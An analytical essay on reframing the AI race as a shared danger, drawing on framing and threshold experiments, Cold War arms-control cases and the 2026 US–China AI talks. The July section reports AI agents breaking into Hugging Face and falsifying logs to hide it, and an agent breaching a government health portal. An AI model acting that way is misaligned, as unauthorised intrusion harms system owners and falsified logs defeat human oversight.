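Liberman and colleagues also asked people who knew the players to predict their choices. These predictions did not distinguish players who cooperated from those who defected, and the predictors expected the game's name to matter far less than it did.

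The word "community" may make people want to cooperate, or it may make them expect the other player to cooperate. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues separated these explanations in *Social framing effects* (2012). They first found a similar effect with a "Community Game" and a "Stock Market Game". The name made no difference when only one of the two players controlled her own action, so that she had no opponent's decision to guess. It also made no difference when the players moved in turn, so that the second player already knew what the first had done.

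The name mattered only when both players had to guess what the other would do, which suggests that it works by changing expectations. If the word "community" had made people want to cooperate, it should have raised cooperation in every version. Ellingsen and colleagues therefore regard such names as coordination devices, which help players settle on the same expectation.

A purely selfish player would defect under either name. But many people prefer to cooperate if they think the other player will, so for them the game is an assurance game, and its name can affect whether they cooperate or defect.

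Later experiments make the framing effect look less dependable. Bernold and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, measured how much players cared about other people's payoffs and asked what they expected others to do. The players then decided how much to put into a common pot. Both measures predicted contributions, but framing had only mixed effects.

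*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports the opposite of the original result. In its repeated game, in which players moved in turn, people contributed more under the Wall Street name. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them. This supports the view that names affect behavior by changing expectations, but it also shows that the same name can raise expectations in one setting and lower them in another. It would therefore be risky to assume that replacing "race" with "shared danger" would make a Chinese negotiator expect American restraint, and none of these experiments tested either phrase.

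### Gains and losses in negotiation

Negotiation researchers Max Bazerman and Margaret Neale applied Kahneman and Tversky's work on gains and losses to bargaining. In their 1985 study, participants played management in a simulated labour dispute. Some read that any further concession would be a loss to the company, while others read that any concession from the union would be a gain. Those who read about gains conceded more and reached more agreements.

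Bazerman, Magliozzi and Neale found something similar that year in a simulated market. Some buyers and sellers saw their possible results as net profits, and others saw the same results as expenses to subtract from a fixed sum. The first group made less profit on each deal but more overall, because they completed more deals.

The usual explanation is that an agreement offers a certain result, while holding out for better terms is a gamble. People tend to gamble when they are trying to avoid a loss. An American negotiator who sees each week of delay as losing some of the lead over China should therefore be harder to satisfy than one who sees a limit on China as a gain in American security.

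A warning about extinction also describes a loss, so it may not make negotiators more flexible. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks every option is bad might prefer to gamble that nothing will go wrong. Advocates of an agreement might do better to describe what each country would gain from it. But a government that expects its rival to give way has a reason to keep its own negotiators focused on losses, since the market experiment suggests they would get better terms in any deal they reached.

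### Catastrophe at a known point

Describing AI as a shared danger also gives governments a claim about the payoffs, that everyone loses beyond some point. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how people bargain when they know this. They had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten, without telling them that it represented climate negotiations.

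Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before deciding, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but these pledges were not binding.

If everyone contributes 15 chips, each student spends €6 and the group avoids the loss. A student who contributes nothing while the other nine contribute saves €6, but gives up €0.75 in chip payments and loses €15. Contributing is therefore better for anyone who expects the others to contribute, as in an assurance game.

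Suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each additional chip cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. An expensive chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to the student who buys it, €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment. It is worth €2 to the ten students together. Buying it therefore benefits the group but not the buyer, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

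Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions with ten groups each.

| What the students knew | Average target proposed | Average chips contributed | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 151.9 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 149.1 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 166.3 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
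| Both uncertain | 167.0 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was uncertain, students proposed higher targets than those who knew it, but contributed about half as much. Most of them also broke their pledges, whereas 98 percent of students who knew the threshold contributed at least what they had promised. Two of the groups that knew the threshold failed, each because one person contributed much less than promised.

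Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but even the smallest possible loss, €10, was well above the €5.25 that a student could gain by contributing nothing. The experiment did not include people who doubted that there was any danger. Someone who saw only a 30 percent chance that the €15 loss was real would expect to lose €4.50, and would do better to contribute nothing. An official who regards superintelligence as science fiction has a similar incentive.

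Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested narrower ranges to see how precisely negotiators would need to know the threshold. Four of ten groups avoided catastrophe when the threshold was known to lie between 145 and 155, but none did when the range was 140 to 160.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether a warning partway through a game could restore cooperation. In the experiment, 240 people played ten rounds in groups of six. When players knew the threshold was $120, nine of ten groups contributed enough. When they knew only that it was between $0 and $240, three of ten groups reached $120. When they learned halfway through that the range had narrowed to between $108 and $132, seven of ten did. With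 so few groups, the difference between three and seven could be due to chance. A less precise warning, which left the range at $84 to $156, barely helped.

For AI, the equivalent threshold might be the capability level at which a system could escape human control. Nobody can place that point within 10 percent. If governments behave like these groups, naming the shared danger may lead them to announce ambitious goals and then do much less. The Bletchley declaration fits this pattern. Its signatories acknowledged a potential for catastrophic harm but didn't agree to any limit, though they had other reasons for avoiding limits.

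All the players in these experiments received the same range for the threshold, but governments also disagree about where the danger lies, which may be worse than sharing the same uncertainty. An American official and a Chinese one could each place the threshold just beyond the model that their own country wants to build next. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports conflicting evidence on whether groups do worse when they don't even know the odds.

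Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people cooperate more when facing an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold. Describing AI as a shared danger could therefore produce some restraint, even if not enough.

Barrett and Dannenberg suggest adding a penalty to the treaty. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that did not take part, so countries had a reason to join that did not depend on knowing exactly where the danger began. Negotiators on AI could similarly choose a limit on computing power and cut off chip supplies to anyone who exceeded it. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but every government would know what it was and the penalty for exceeding it.

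### Officials and ordinary people

Most of these players were students or other members of a university community, unlike the people who negotiate over AI. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist, compared the results of parallel experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that the effects on the two groups differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons (11.7 percent) after correction for the number of tests. They found that this result survived many robustness tests, though they also qualified it.

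Kertzer's result makes it harder to dismiss an experiment simply because the participants were students. The label experiment with Israeli pilots supports this, as do five experiments by the political scientist Curtis Bram, in which local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. But finding no significant difference between two groups does not prove that they respond alike, especially if few officials took part.

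Kertzer also argues that many differences in political attitudes come from who the elites are rather than what they know, according to the part of his abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020). If he is right, professionals in the seven-country survey may not have put less weight on safety because they understand AI better.

These comparisons cover how officials respond as individuals. A negotiator also has government instructions, which may not change when the negotiator's own expectations do.

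### AI exercises with policymakers

Some exercises deal with AI directly, but their organisers have not used them to test the effects of framing. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. This was one session, and the increased risk of invasion was part of the game, not a measurement of how China would respond.

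RAND runs a larger series called Infinite Potential. Rich Girven of RAND says it has included 52 sessions across nine crisis scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so the average session had about 13 players.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants acted as senior American officials responding to rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about a virus made with AI. The 119 participants in those exercises, who included senior officials, proposed measures such as better biological surveillance and closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread.

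Participants in both scenarios advised the American government, so the exercises produced recommendations for the United States but did not measure how often rivals agree. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that every scenario in the series presents an acute crisis for American national or economic security. That is a sensible way to prepare a government, but it means that all the players start from a national frame.

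The White House held its own exercise in 2022, when Jake Sullivan organised a simulation of an AI arms race with China. Its results are classified, according to the news digest *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*

RAND's format would suit a proper test of framing. Every group could get the same facts about the crisis, with half reading a briefing about a race and half reading one about a danger that both countries share. The organisers could count how many groups recommended talks with Beijing and record what limits they would accept.

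### What diplomacy adds

Games played for a few euros are a poor model of national security decisions, but some people still cooperate when the stakes are higher. *A Public Dilemma* analyses a television show on which contestants played a prisoner's dilemma for large sums and cooperated 40 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that concern for reputation partly explains this. Viewers may admire a contestant for sharing the prize, but the same concern could make a president less willing to cooperate with China, since voters may punish apparent concessions.

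A president may also misjudge those voters. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared surveys of 4,852 members of the foreign policy elite and 13,687 Americans between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. Officials could therefore reject an agreement for fear of opposition from voters who would have accepted it.

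Laboratory players can also easily check what others have done. In Hurlstone and colleagues' game, everyone saw each player's contribution on screen after every round. A government that agrees to limit its AI development has to worry about secret data centres and military projects, and changing how AI development is described will not help it find out whether a rival is cheating.

The experimenter's neutrality may matter most. Both players in the label experiments hear the same name from someone with no interest in who wins, whereas in diplomacy the description often comes from the rival. If Washington calls AI a shared danger while American companies are ahead, Beijing may suspect it of trying to preserve their lead. On the television show, a contestant's promise predicted that contestant's own choice well, but opponents who heard one were no more likely to cooperate.

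## How reframing worked in earlier arms negotiations

Unlike players in laboratory games, governments bargaining over nuclear weapons had to deal with rivals who might be hiding weapons and powerful people at home who wanted more of them. In several cases from the nuclear age, someone changed how governments described the contest, and the results varied widely. For each case, it helps to ask what the old frame was, who changed it, which negotiating positions changed and what else was changing at the time.

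### The bomber and missile gaps

In July 1955 the Soviet air force showed off its new long-range bombers at an air display in Moscow. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of the agency's estimates, the same ten Bison jets appear to have flown past in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20 and inferred a fleet of up to 40. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) instead describes ten bombers of two types that passed six times and looked like 60. In both accounts, the display misled American analysts, who soon forecast a large Soviet bomber force. The analysts made the same mistake about missiles after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957.

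| Weapon | American forecast | Soviet force |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, mid-1959 | 400 Bison and 300 Bear (March 1956) | Fewer than 100 Bison ever built; about 100 Bear kept in service |
| ICBMs, mid-1960 to mid-1961 | Up to 500 missiles (December 1957) | See next row |
| ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | 140–200 (February 1960) | 10–25 (September 1961 estimate) |

The missile figures come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which adds that even the figure of 10–25 was somewhat high.

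The old frame was that the United States was losing a race. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who wanted to be president, held three months of hearings on air power in 1956. General Curtis LeMay told him that the Soviet Union would be stronger from 1958 and might therefore feel it should attack. Symington's subcommittee concluded that the country had too few modern long-range bombers and no programme to build enough (*The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). He later complained to President Eisenhower that the CIA "vastly understates" Soviet missile testing, although the agency's forecast already reached 500 missiles (Symington, *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*).

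Self-interest affected the estimates of Soviet missile numbers. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study by Bird and Bird for the CIA and the Kennedy Library, points out that the highest figures came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. In 1960 the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of 1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. Low figures suited the Army and Navy because they were competing with the Air Force for money, but even their estimates were too high. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also encouraged the error by boasting in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs. American intelligence analysts accepted the boast as fact that June.

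### How hard the correction was

American spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases in July 1956, and the photographs showed no Bison bombers at any of them. *Metz, France*, a page on a museum's website, describes how the White House used the photographs to refuse the Air Force more B-52 bombers. But the White House could not reveal the source of its evidence, so the public argument continued.

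Missiles were harder to assess, because officials had to show that launch sites did not exist. A photograph of an empty field showed only that this field was empty, and according to the CIA history, analysts refused to treat a lack of evidence for missile sites as evidence that there were none. Sherman Kent, who ran the agency's estimates, wrote in a draft briefing of February 1961 that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers because the weapon was too important to leave out.

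Satellites eventually settled the matter. The first successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights together. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to late 1961. The September estimate, reproduced in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), made a "sharp downward revision", but the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented. He thought the Soviet Union already had about 50 launchers and would have 250 by mid-1963, while his colleagues expected 75 to 125 by then.

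Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled reaching the right answer much sooner. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he said he had found within weeks of taking office in January 1961 that the gap favoured the United States, by roughly 6,000 warheads to 300. When he told reporters, they ran out to file the story, and Republicans asked for the election to be rerun. He also remembered that the CIA had agreed with him, but its missile estimates stayed high until the summer. He was counting all strategic warheads, most of them on bombers, so he could have been right about the overall balance before anyone had settled the number of missiles.

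### Why the buying continued

The intelligence estimates changed much more than procurement did. Bird and Bird report that the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. According to a budget review published by the State Department, the new administration proposed early in 1961 to add about $2 billion to the next year's defence budget, with more than half for strategic forces and continental air defence.

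McNamara resisted the largest requests. For the 1963 budget, he recommended buying 100 Minuteman missiles for fixed sites; the Air Force had asked for 600 (McNamara, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*). The general in charge of the bomber and missile force wanted 10,000 Minutemen in all, which the Air Force's chief cut to 3,000. The government eventually bought 1,000. McNamara recalled that Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, had thought about 400 might be enough.

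Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said he had to plan years ahead because missiles took so long to build. A force ordered in 1962 would not be ready for five to seven years, so he planned for the "most probable worst case", the largest Soviet force he considered realistic. Congress was also pressing him to buy more. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, according to *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967). In the same speech, he said that 400 warheads could destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He later acknowledged that the country had bought far more than it needed for deterrence.

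The false belief in a missile gap helped start the build-up, but it can't explain the decision to buy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, because officials settled on that number after they knew the truth. McNamara had corrected the mistake about who was ahead, but officials still saw the competition as a race and went from trying to catch up to trying to stay ahead. That may have encouraged the Soviet build-up of the later 1960s, as people who think talk of an AI race is self-fulfilling would expect.

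Satellites had also begun to cover Soviet territory in August 1960, and a new president had taken office in January 1961. No arms limits followed at once. The satellites had refuted the missile gap, but they helped negotiators more by later making limits possible, because the Soviet–American agreements of 1972 relied on each side's ability to count the other's launchers from space.

### The Soviet–American turn of 1983–1987

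In 1983 both superpowers still described their relations as a struggle that one side could lose. In March, President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down missiles in flight. In November, new American missiles began arriving in Western Europe to counter Soviet SS-20s, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range weapons.

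That autumn, scientists described nuclear war differently. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a study in *Science* of the smoke that burning cities would send into the atmosphere. They calculated that after an exchange of several thousand megatons, the smoke could block most sunlight and lower temperatures on land to between −15 and −25°C. Soviet modellers also found severe cooling. If these "nuclear winter" studies were right, a country that struck first and met no retaliation could still ruin its own harvests. Later models found milder cooling, and scientists continued to disagree about how severe it would be.

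Like loss of control over AI, nuclear winter would harm the apparent winner too. But the prospect did not sway the negotiators at first. The Soviets walked out of the talks about three weeks after Sagan and his colleagues presented their findings in public, and the two governments did not agree to resume talks until January 1985.

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In what he called "new thinking", he argued that neither superpower could make itself safe by making the other less safe, and that human survival mattered more than the struggle between social systems. That November, he and Reagan declared in Geneva that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had been using almost the same words since 1982, but now both leaders endorsed them. They also promised not to seek military superiority, which contradicted the race frame more directly. However,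 the statement removed no weapons, and the two leaders remained as far apart as before on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative.

Reagan and Gorbachev came close to a much larger agreement in Reykjavik in October 1986, where they discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Both leaders feared nuclear war and wanted to abolish the weapons, but Reagan valued SDI as protection against cheating and Gorbachev saw it as a threat.

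The Soviet negotiating position then changed. Moscow had already dropped its demand to count British and French missiles. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making an agreement on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI, and he accepted inspections on Soviet soil. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 of which were Soviet.

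### What moved Gorbachev

Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that the nuclear winter models had been a great stimulus to him. His account is relevant, but he gave it long afterwards, and leaders may prefer to remember acting on science rather than out of weakness. There are at least four competing explanations for why he acted.

The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth emphasise economic decline. The Soviet economy was growing slowly, the armed forces consumed a large share of it, and falling oil prices weakened it further in 1986. That gave any Soviet leader a reason to seek calmer relations. Economic decline explains the INF Treaty less well, because Moscow had already paid for the missiles and scrapping them saved little. The economy had also been stagnating under Gorbachev's predecessors, who did not make the same concessions.

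Military bargaining explains the terms of the 1987 INF Treaty better than reframing does. Reagan proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981, when the Soviet Union had deployed them and the United States had not, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1987 the United States had deployed missiles that could hit Soviet targets within minutes, and Moscow could get them removed by giving up its own. But Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks when the American missiles first arrived, so pressure alone did not determine the Soviet response.

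The change of leader fits the timing best. Three elderly Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and the major concessions came under their successor, Mikhail Gorbachev. This explanation is hard to separate from the one based on ideas, because Gorbachev brought the new thinking with him. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contacts between Soviet and Western scientists helped supply and spread such ideas. In 1986, for example, American scientists worked with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. This showed Soviet officials that they could admit foreign monitors without disaster.

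The most plausible account combines these causes. Economic strain and the American missiles gave Moscow reasons to bargain, and the new thinking helped Gorbachev accept unequal cuts and foreign inspectors, which he could otherwise have seen as humiliating. Reagan's change of tone also mattered, because he would have struggled to win support for a treaty at home if he had still spoken only of an evil empire. Citing this case as proof that a shared danger brings rivals together is misleading without mentioning that the Soviet Union, the weaker side, made most of the concessions.

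### The treaties banning nuclear weapons and landmines

The nuclear powers usually discuss their weapons in terms of deterrence and the balance among themselves. After 2010, a group of governments including Austria, Mexico and Norway worked with the Red Cross and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons to present nuclear weapons as a humanitarian problem. They asked what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether anyone could help the survivors. At conferences in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna in 2013 and 2014, experts said no relief organisation could cope. Attendance grew from 127 governments to 158. Under this framing, countries without nuclear weapons had as much right to speak as those with thousands, because fallout and famine could reach them too.

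The campaigners also changed the forum. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus, so any member can block a negotiation. Supporters of a ban went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could start one. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations and have not joined the treaty, and the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend ever to join.

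Many governments therefore took a new position, but most had already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, so joining the ban treaty required little of them. The framing had less influence in Norway and Sweden, where joining would have required more, even though no new evidence had suggested that nuclear explosions were less harmful. Norway hosted the first conference, but stayed out of the treaty negotiations after a change of government and remained under NATO's nuclear protection. Sweden voted for the treaty but decided in 2019 not to sign, and joined NATO in 2024.

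Relations between Russia and the West also worsened during these years, which made nuclear-armed governments less willing to disarm. Supporters expect the treaty to work slowly, by making the weapons shameful, and a few years is too short a time to rule that out. So far, though, it has not visibly changed any nuclear-armed state's arsenal.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines provided a model. Armies treated mines as ordinary defensive equipment, but campaigners described them as weapons that maim farmers and children long after a war. Canada moved the negotiations out of the consensus-based UN forum and invited willing governments to sign within about a year. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out, but former users and producers such as Britain, France and Italy joined. The treaty achieved a larger change than the nuclear ban did, because those countries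 gave up weapons they had.

Landmines were also easier to give up. The Red Cross published a study in 1996 that questioned their military value, and retired commanders supported its conclusions. In 2025, five countries that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. The humanitarian case against them was as strong as before, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, these governments thought they might need mines.

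### When a new frame has mattered

One clear failure was the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946 and which would have handed dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Hatz describes how officials seriously discussed this idea between 1944 and 1951. Although the bombing of Hiroshima had made the danger plain to everyone, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it appeared to preserve American dominance.

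| Case | Receptive leaders | Means of checking | Cost of restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Some in Washington, none in Moscow | Proposed inspections | Very high for the side without the bomb | Rejected |
| Missile gap, 1961 | Partly in Washington | New satellites | High, in the view of the armed services | Lower estimates, continued build-up |
| Reykjavik, 1986 | On both sides | Inspections under discussion | Too high: limits on SDI | No agreement |
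| INF Treaty, 1987 | On both sides | Inspections and satellites | Tolerable: other nuclear weapons remained | 2,692 missiles destroyed |
| Nuclear ban, 2017 | Few in nuclear-armed states | Left largely to later agreement | Low for most supporters, high for nuclear powers | No nuclear-armed members |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | In many states, some major powers absent | Mostly states' own reports | Low for many armies | Many users joined, some major ones did not |

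In these cases, a new frame changed the positions of countries that had the weapons when their leaders were receptive and the sacrifices restraint required were acceptable. Agreements between rivals also needed leaders on both sides to be receptive at the same time. The more a country could gain by cheating, the more verification seems to matter. A government that secretly keeps some landmines gains little, so the landmine treaty can rely largely on reports. A secret nuclear missile is worth much more, which is why the INF Treaty needed inspectors. If secretly building a superintelligence could bring a decisive strategic advantage, an AI agreement would need stricter checks than either treaty.

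These are patterns in six hand-picked cases, and it would be easy to find three conditions that fit any such set after the event.

 

Reykjavik produced no agreement, even though it had the same leaders, frightening science and joint statement as the INF Treaty, so these factors alone don't explain the treaty's success. Hatz reports that historians of the early nuclear years are similarly cautious, because they have a single case, a possibly biased record and no way to know what would otherwise have happened. Success can also be temporary. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

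### Where the comparison with AI fails

The United States and the Soviet Union owned all the missiles they agreed to destroy in 1987. But private companies build the most capable AI models, so a president who promised restraint would also have to bind companies that did not sign the agreement and might lobby against it. Missile manufacturers lobbied too, but unlike AI companies, they could not sell their products to the public during the talks.

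AI is also useful in ways that missiles are not. A nuclear missile can deter an attack without leaving its silo, so governments could keep their arsenals and still agree never to fight a nuclear war. An AI model is useful only when people run it. The same model may help a hospital, a bank and an army, so restraint means giving up more benefits, and forbidden uses are harder to separate from permitted ones.

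The INF negotiators needed a way to tell banned missiles from permitted ones. A stage of the banned SS-20 looked much like a stage of a longer-range missile that the Soviet Union could keep, so American inspectors monitored the factory gate at Votkinsk. One of the works Hatz reviews concludes from this case that governments should make permitted and restricted AI systems technically easier to distinguish before trying to verify an agreement. This may be harder with AI than with missile stages, which inspectors could measure, because two copies of the same model may differ only in what their users ask them to do.

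The thresholds are also less clear for AI. The INF Treaty defined its missiles by range, but Scott points out in *Beyond the Space Race* that AI progress is continuous and that researchers have no agreed definition of AGI. Barrett and Dannenberg's players mostly failed when they did not know where catastrophe began, which suggests that this difference is serious.

The nuclear negotiators did not know the threshold for catastrophe either. Sagan thought the threshold for a nuclear winter might lie between 500 and 2,000 warheads, but others disputed this. The INF Treaty did not depend on the answer, because its negotiators based it on something they could count. A limit on the computing power used to train a model would work in the same way, though governments would have to revise it as developers learned to get more capability from less computing power.

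Counting would still be harder with AI. American intelligence took years, using spy planes, satellites and a Soviet informant, to establish that the Soviet Union had only a few launchers for a very large rocket. A satellite may find a big data centre, but it cannot show what its computers are doing. One study in Hatz's review argues that checks on AI could become as manageable as past nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and develop the methods for checking early. Another warns that chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect, and that anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, which has no close nuclear parallel.

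Governments also disagree more about the danger of AI than they did about that of nuclear weapons. Officials still dispute whether AI could escape human control, whereas nobody after Hiroshima doubted that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Sharing safety methods might help persuade a rival, but Hatz cites research on nuclear cooperation showing that more complex safety technologies require more trust and close technical contact to share. An American laboratory that taught a Chinese one how to control a powerful model might also reveal how to build it.

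## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments discussed how to warn each other when an AI model goes wrong, a simpler goal than teaching each other how to control powerful models. President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, talked about AI when they met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. American officials kept describing AI as a race throughout those months, so the talks let readers compare what the American government said with what it offered and refused.

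ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), a collection of expert comments, describes an earlier round of AI talks, held in Geneva in 2024 under President Biden, that made little progress. Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. Later that year, in Lima, Biden and Xi issued a joint statement on the need to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

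### Beijing in May

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and withheld it from the public because it could destabilise cybersecurity. Members of the Trump administration, which had opposed restrictions on AI developers, began to say that some regulation might be prudent. ChinaFile's editors write that Mythos "seems to have spooked officials" into opening a dialogue with China. Beijing was also worried, because Chinese officials had asked for access to the model and did not get it, and someone might one day use it or a similar one against China.

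Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On the sidelines, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a protocol to keep nonstate actors from getting hold of the most powerful models. This shared danger is convenient for both governments because the threat comes from criminals or terrorists, so they can work against it together without either slowing its own AI development.

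The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit, published on 17 May, lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm exports, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Two days later, asked about AI, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House evidently did not see the dialogue as something to advertise. It may also have had little to announce, since neither side had published a date or an agenda.

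Institutions in both countries expected modest results. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the summit with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, expected future meetings to manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the core conflicts (*Predictability Without Breakthrough*, 2026).

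### The July breach

In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, cites both incidents as examples of what a US–China warning system might have to handle.

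A government could mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agents had entered a Chinese power company's computers. Beijing would have seen American intruders covering their tracks, and Washington would have had no agreed way to explain that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction for such cases.

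The governments had agreed to a dialogue in May, before the breach, so the breach did not cause the talks. On 21 July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on several sources, that they were planning talks for September. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July, one day before the Reuters story, that its own agents were probably responsible. The plan to meet was almost certainly older than that discovery, though the breach could have influenced what officials discussed.

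### Washington in September

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Beforehand, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had discussed an emergency mechanism for the two countries to tell each other about serious AI incidents. At the summit, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both under the seventh of its eight items. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but says that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

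The announcements left out most of what a working channel needs. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Washington can only warn Beijing about what OpenAI or Anthropic has told it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for passing a report on, and would probably need technical staff to do it.

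Experts disagree about the threshold for a call. Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Australian breach had happened in China, it would have led to a call under Triolo's threshold but might not have under Chan's.

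The channel was not yet operating by mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American case for the talks. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

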